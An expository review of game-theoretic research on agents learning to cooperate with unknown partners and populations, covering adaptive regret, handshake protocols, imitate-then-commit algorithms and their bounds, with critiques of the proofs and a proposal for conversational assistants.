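Suppose an agent earns 2 on each day when it and its partner keep to the same side of the road, and 0 when they don't. The partner can also stay at home, which gives the agent 1. One kind of partner keeps left until the agent first keeps right, and then stays at home forever. Another kind keeps right until the agent first keeps left, and then also stays at home forever. An agent that knew its partner's kind would earn 2 a day. Otherwise it has to pick a side on the first day, and a wrong choice leaves it with at most 1 a day from then on. It can do no better than toss a coin, which gives an expected long-run average of 1.5 a day.

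Loftin and Oliehoek call the shortfall of 0.5 adaptive regret. If $V(\pi, \rho)$ is the agent's long-run average payoff from policy $\pi$ with partner $\rho$, the adaptive regret is

$$\max_e V(e, \rho) - V(\pi, \rho),$$

where $e$ ranges over the policies that repeat one action forever. This counts how the partner would have reacted to $e$. The ordinary regret of a no-regret learner treats the partner's actions as fixed. Once the partner stays at home, both sides of the road earn 1, so an agent that chose wrongly has almost no ordinary regret although it has lost half its income.

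### Partners who forgive

People rarely punish one mistake forever, so the main theorem concerns partners who always forgive. A partner is *open-ended* if the long-run average an agent gets by committing to a fixed action doesn't depend on what the agent did before.

Even a forgiving partner can be hard to test. For example, a partner might keep to whichever side the agent has used more often so far. If the agent has kept left for 100 days, it has to keep right for 101 days before the partner follows. A 50-day trial of keeping right would earn nothing, so keeping right would look worthless. Guarantees for earlier algorithms relied on the assumption that a trial of some fixed or slowly growing length would show how good an action is, which is false for this partner.

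Now let the two players choose among $N$ identical levers, earning 1 if they pull the same one and 0 otherwise. For $N \ge 3$, Loftin and Oliehoek show that every learning algorithm has some open-ended partner with whom its adaptive regret is at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N-2}{N} - \delta\right)^2,$$

where $\delta$ can be as small as we like. With ten levers this is about 0.32, and it approaches one half as $N$ grows.

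The proof constructs a partner for the given algorithm. If the agent eventually settles on one lever, the partner pulls at random until the agent has almost certainly settled. From then on, whenever the agent pulls the lever it was least likely to settle on, the partner pulls it too. Otherwise, the partner keeps pulling at random. With ten levers, the agent has at most a 10% chance of having settled on that lever, so it earns at most about $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$, whereas committing to that lever would have earned 1.

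If the agent never stops experimenting, the partner estimates how long the agent is likely to stay with its current lever, pulls at random for that long, and then starts matching it. The agent nearly always switches too early and earns about 0.1, although it would have earned 1 by staying with any lever. If an algorithm decides at random whether to settle, the formula above uses whichever partner does more damage.

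A partner this elaborate needs to know the agent's algorithm, and if that algorithm may or may not settle, it may be that no computer program can implement the partner. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable agent could succeed with every computable open-ended partner, and suggest assuming instead that partners adapt only when they have reason to. For example, a partner who is certain that the agent will keep left gains nothing by threatening to stay at home, because simply keeping left earns as much and is less complicated.

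### Partners who learn and get on with each other

*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) restricts the partners in another way, by assuming that the agent will join a population whose members learn from experience and already cooperate well with each other. The peer-reviewed version, *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations* (Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin, 2025), revises the results.

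Two players repeat a game with $N$ actions for $T$ rounds. Each player has a private type that determines their payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1. The model makes two assumptions about the population.

A player is *consistent* if, whatever the other player does,

$$\frac{1}{T}\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[G(a, b_t) - G(a_t, b_t)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the player's own action and the other's in round $t$, and $G$ is the player's payoff. This is the no-regret property with a deadline. The villagers who hunt on 3 days in 10 fail it for small $\varepsilon$, because always hunting would have earned them more.

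Two players are *compatible* if they do nearly as well together as in some Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is Pareto-optimal here if no other Nash equilibrium makes one player better off without making the other worse off. If $v_i$ is player $i$'s payoff in the Pareto-optimal equilibrium and $u_i$ is the player's actual average payoff, then $v_i - u_i \le \varepsilon$ must hold for both players, again with probability at least $1-\delta$. A population is *socially intelligent* if every member is consistent and every pair is compatible.

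Bandyopadhyay and colleagues illustrate this with an experienced and an inexperienced surgeon who operate together. The experienced surgeon's payoff comes first.

| | Inexperienced: fast | Inexperienced: balanced | Inexperienced: cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experienced: fast** | 4, 2 | 5, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **Experienced: balanced** | 5, 4 | 6, 6 | 4, 5 |
| **Experienced: cautious** | 3, 3 | 4, 5 | 7, 7 |

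If both surgeons settle on the balanced approach, neither has any regret, since neither gains by changing alone. But they aren't compatible, because they earn 6 each and could earn 7 each if both were cautious.

The agent's task is to keep its *altruistic regret* low. This is the total by which the partner falls short of $v^*$, the lowest payoff that the partner receives in any Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium:

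$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[v^* - G_{\text{partner}}(a_t, b_t)\right].$$

Altruistic regret doesn't include the agent's own payoff, and it is a modest standard. Suppose two drivers meet at a narrow bridge. The one who crosses first earns 1, the one who waits earns 0.5, and both earn 0 if they both go or both wait. An agent that always goes first has zero altruistic regret with a partner who always waits.

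### The handshake

Members of a population need a way to recognise each other's types, and an outsider may not know it. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues describe a handshake protocol for this purpose.

1. For the first $k$ rounds, play a sequence of actions that encodes your type.
2. If the other player's actions match no type's code, switch for good to a standard no-regret algorithm, which favours actions in proportion to how well they would have done so far.
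3. Otherwise, play the equilibrium that the population has agreed on for this pair of types.
4. If your regret grows beyond a set limit, the other player may be an impostor, so switch to the no-regret algorithm for good.

If members are compatible but not consistent, nothing limits what they do after a failed handshake. In one construction, one action gives the player who chooses it a payoff of 0, and each of the other $N-1$ actions gives a payoff of 1, whatever the other player does. Each player opens with a random code of $k-1$ actions and must then give the correct answer to the other's code. After a wrong answer, the partner chooses the zero-payoff action for the rest of the game, so its altruistic regret grows by 1 every round. A consistent partner could not do this, because any other action would have given it a higher payoff.

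With $K$ recorded games, the altruistic regret in this construction is at least

$$\frac{T-k}{e}\cdot\frac{N-2}{N-1}\cdot\min\left\{\frac{1}{2},\ \frac{(N-1)^{k-1}-1}{2K+1}\right\},$$

where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. With 11 actions and a five-round handshake there are 10,000 codes. After 10,000 recorded games, the agent still costs its partner at least 17% of the payoff in the remaining rounds, and after a million games the bound falls to 0.17%.

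Loftin and colleagues had earlier derived a higher requirement. They assume that all $N^{2k}$ possible histories of a $k$-round handshake are equally likely, and that an agent facing an unrecorded one guesses correctly with probability $N^{-k}$. If the records contain $M$ different histories, the agent fails with probability

$$\left(1-N^{-k}\right)\left(1-\frac{M}{N^{2k}}\right).$$

Keeping this below $\delta$ requires

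$$M \ge \frac{N^{3k} - \delta N^{3k} - N^{2k}}{N^k - 1},$$

which grows in proportion to $N^{2k}$, as their theorem states. However, the printed formula has $N-1$ in the denominator, and the last line of the proof gives the growth as $N^{3k}$. Both are slips. With two actions, a three-round handshake and $\delta = 0.1$, the printed formula asks for 397 different histories when only 64 exist, while the corrected one asks for 57. Since random games repeat histories, collecting 57 different ones would take about 138 games on average.

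The 2025 version replaces this argument with the construction with codes, where the requirement grows as $(N-1)^{k-1}$. With ten actions and five rounds, that is 6,561 rather than 10 billion. The lower figure is easier to defend, because an agent can choose its own opening moves from the records and needs to know only how to answer the partner's moves. For $N=2$, though, the new bound is zero and therefore uninformative.

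Consistency without compatibility isn't enough either. Suppose each player's payoff depends only on the other player's action. Partners of one type earn 4 if the agent chooses A and 2 if it chooses B, and partners of another type earn the reverse. A partner's own actions don't affect its payoff, so it can't have any regret, and its behaviour need not reveal its type. The agent can then only guess, and the partner earns 3 per round on average instead of 4, however many games the agent has studied.

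A population that meets both conditions can combine these difficulties if its members use a handshake and, after a failed one, switch to consistent play that conceals their types. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues show that an agent without records can then lose payoff in proportion to the number of rounds left. The number of records it needs grows as $N^{k-2}$. But the handshake can now last only about $\varepsilon T$ rounds, because any payoff lost during it has to stay within the tolerance. In a game of 200 rounds with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is about ten rounds.

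### Imitate, then commit

Copying a member for the whole game would require records of long histories. Loftin and colleagues propose copying only the opening, then relying on the partner's own learning. In the 2025 version, the agent plays as follows.

1. From the $K$ recorded games, work out how often members took each action after each history.
2. For the first $\tilde T$ rounds, choose actions with these frequencies, or at random if the records don't contain the current history.
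3. Calculate $z_{ij}$, the share of these rounds in which the agent took action $i$ and the partner action $j$.
4. Draw one of the partner's actions $j$ with probability $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}$. Look at the rounds in which the partner took that action, and note how often the agent took each of its own actions in them.
5. Choose actions with those frequencies in every remaining round, whatever the partner does.

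The researchers describe the opening as a way of learning the partner's type, but these steps never identify it. The frequencies are enough.

Suppose everyone in a town drives on the left on odd dates and on the right on even dates. During the opening, the agent and its partner each drive on the left half the time, and they always match. If the agent then continued with its average behaviour, it would choose a side by coin toss every day, and its partner could match it only half the time. Step 4 makes the agent toss the coin once and stay on that side. A partner that learns from experience will follow, and the two will match again.

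In general, let $G(j,i)$ be the partner's payoff when it takes action $j$ and the agent action $i$. If the partner plays a best response $b$ to the agent's commitment, it earns on average

$$\sum_j z_j \max_b \sum_i \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, G(b,i) \;\ge\; \sum_{i,j} z_{ij}\, G(j,i).$$

The inequality holds because the partner could always have stayed with action $j$. The right side is the partner's average payoff in the opening, which compatibility keeps near or above an equilibrium payoff. A consistent partner then has a reason to play nearly a best response.

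Bandyopadhyay and colleagues state that the expected altruistic regret per round is at most

$$\varepsilon_1 + \delta_1 + \frac{T-\tilde T}{T}(\varepsilon_0+\delta_0) + \min\left\{1,\ \frac{N^{2(\tilde T+1)}\,\tilde T\log K}{K}\right\}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_0$ and $\delta_0$ are the tolerances for consistency over the whole game, and $\varepsilon_1$ and $\delta_1$ are those for compatibility over the opening. The last term accounts for imperfect imitation. The 2024 version also multiplied it by the number of types.

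The following figures are for $N = 2$ actions. The last column shows what the pair loses per round of the opening if a handshake uses up an entire round.

| Imitated rounds $\tilde T$ | Factor $N^{2(\tilde T+1)}$ | Records that bring the last term down to 0.1 | Loss from a one-round handshake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,096 | 3.1 million | 0.2 |
| 10 | 4.2 million | 9.6 billion | 0.1 |
| 20 | 4.4 × 10¹² | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ | 0.05 |

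In a game of 20 rounds, imitating only the first five reduces the dominant factor in the number of records needed about a billionfold. But a short opening helps only if members of the population already do well together within it, which $\varepsilon_1$ measures. If the population has a long handshake, the agent must imitate for longer, and the number of records needed rises steeply again.

Three million records is also far more than a task with five two-way choices should need. Before the fifth move, a pair can have had only 341 different histories, counting the empty one. Using 341 instead of 4,096 reduces the requirement to about 209,000 records, which is still a lot.

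The bound also seems to omit a loss. A consistent partner has low regret over the whole game, so if it does well in the opening, it can play badly later and still be consistent. In the town that swaps sides, suppose the opening lasts 20 days out of 200. The partner matches the agent on all 20 days, whereas always keeping left or always keeping right would have matched on only 10. It can therefore mismatch the agent on 10 later days and still have no regret, which is a loss of 0.05 per day averaged over the game. Adding $\tilde T/T$ to the bound would be enough to cover this, so the result essentially holds when the opening is a small part of the game.

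### Which partners satisfy the conditions?

The guarantee suits long games, because learners need many rounds to bring their average regret close to zero. With two actions, the standard no-regret algorithm keeps expected regret below 0.13 per round over 20 rounds and below 0.02 over 1,000. People may need longer, as those villagers would. An agent that commits to hunting has to wait while its partner learns that hunting gives a higher payoff.

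Consistency also excludes some people who cooperate well. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and the other player 0. Two people who always cooperate each have a regret of 1 per round, because regret is calculated as if the other would not have retaliated against defection. As Bandyopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge, only mutual defection leaves both players without regret. It is also the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, so it counts as successful cooperation under the model. Drivers who take turns at the narrow bridge don't meet the formula for compatibility either, because they average 0.75 each, while in either equilibrium one of them would earn 1.

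Loftin and colleagues call the commitment "coercive". After the opening, the agent stops responding and the partner must do all the adapting. This does the partner little harm as measured by altruistic regret, which compares the partner's payoff only with its payoff in its worst Pareto-optimal equilibrium. If the agent goes first at the bridge throughout the opening, it will go first every day afterwards, even if the partner would much rather take turns. The agent would also not respond to a surgeon whose needs change halfway through a series of operations, but the model excludes this case by keeping payoffs fixed.

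These results are all theorems about two players repeating a single decision, and no experiment tests the method's performance. The bounds describe worst cases, so an agent might need far fewer records in an ordinary population, especially if it can generalise from one history to a similar one. The model assumes that the records include each player's type, which real records seldom do, although the 2025 algorithm does not use this information.

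### A proposal for conversational agents

Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, propose applying the same model to language-model assistants. In their hypothetical example, a team leader, Alice, spends weeks teaching an assistant to give considerate feedback, but it still writes curtly under pressure and distributes work unfairly. In response, her colleagues stop mentioning their personal constraints. The assistant doesn't ask about them, and Alice eventually gives up on it.

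An assistant trained on conversations between people could fail here because it may not copy human behaviour accurately over a long history, and because its mistakes may lead people to behave in ways the training conversations don't contain. Çelikok and colleagues suggest that imitation may therefore be the wrong training objective, and that designers could use the fact that people adapt and have conventions for working with new colleagues.

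The paper restates the 2024 bound and reports no experiment. The bound would be useless if applied directly to conversation. If each side could choose among only 1,000 messages, imitating a single exchange would already give a factor of $1{,}000^4$, or a trillion. Alice's reaction is also a problem for the commitment phase, because a user who has stopped using the assistant can't adapt to it. *Multi-Agent Autonomous Decision Making in Artificial Intelligence* (Bandyopadhyay, 2025), a doctoral dissertation with chapters on both lines of work, also presents the guarantees as theory. The possible uses it mentions include a health coach and factory robots.
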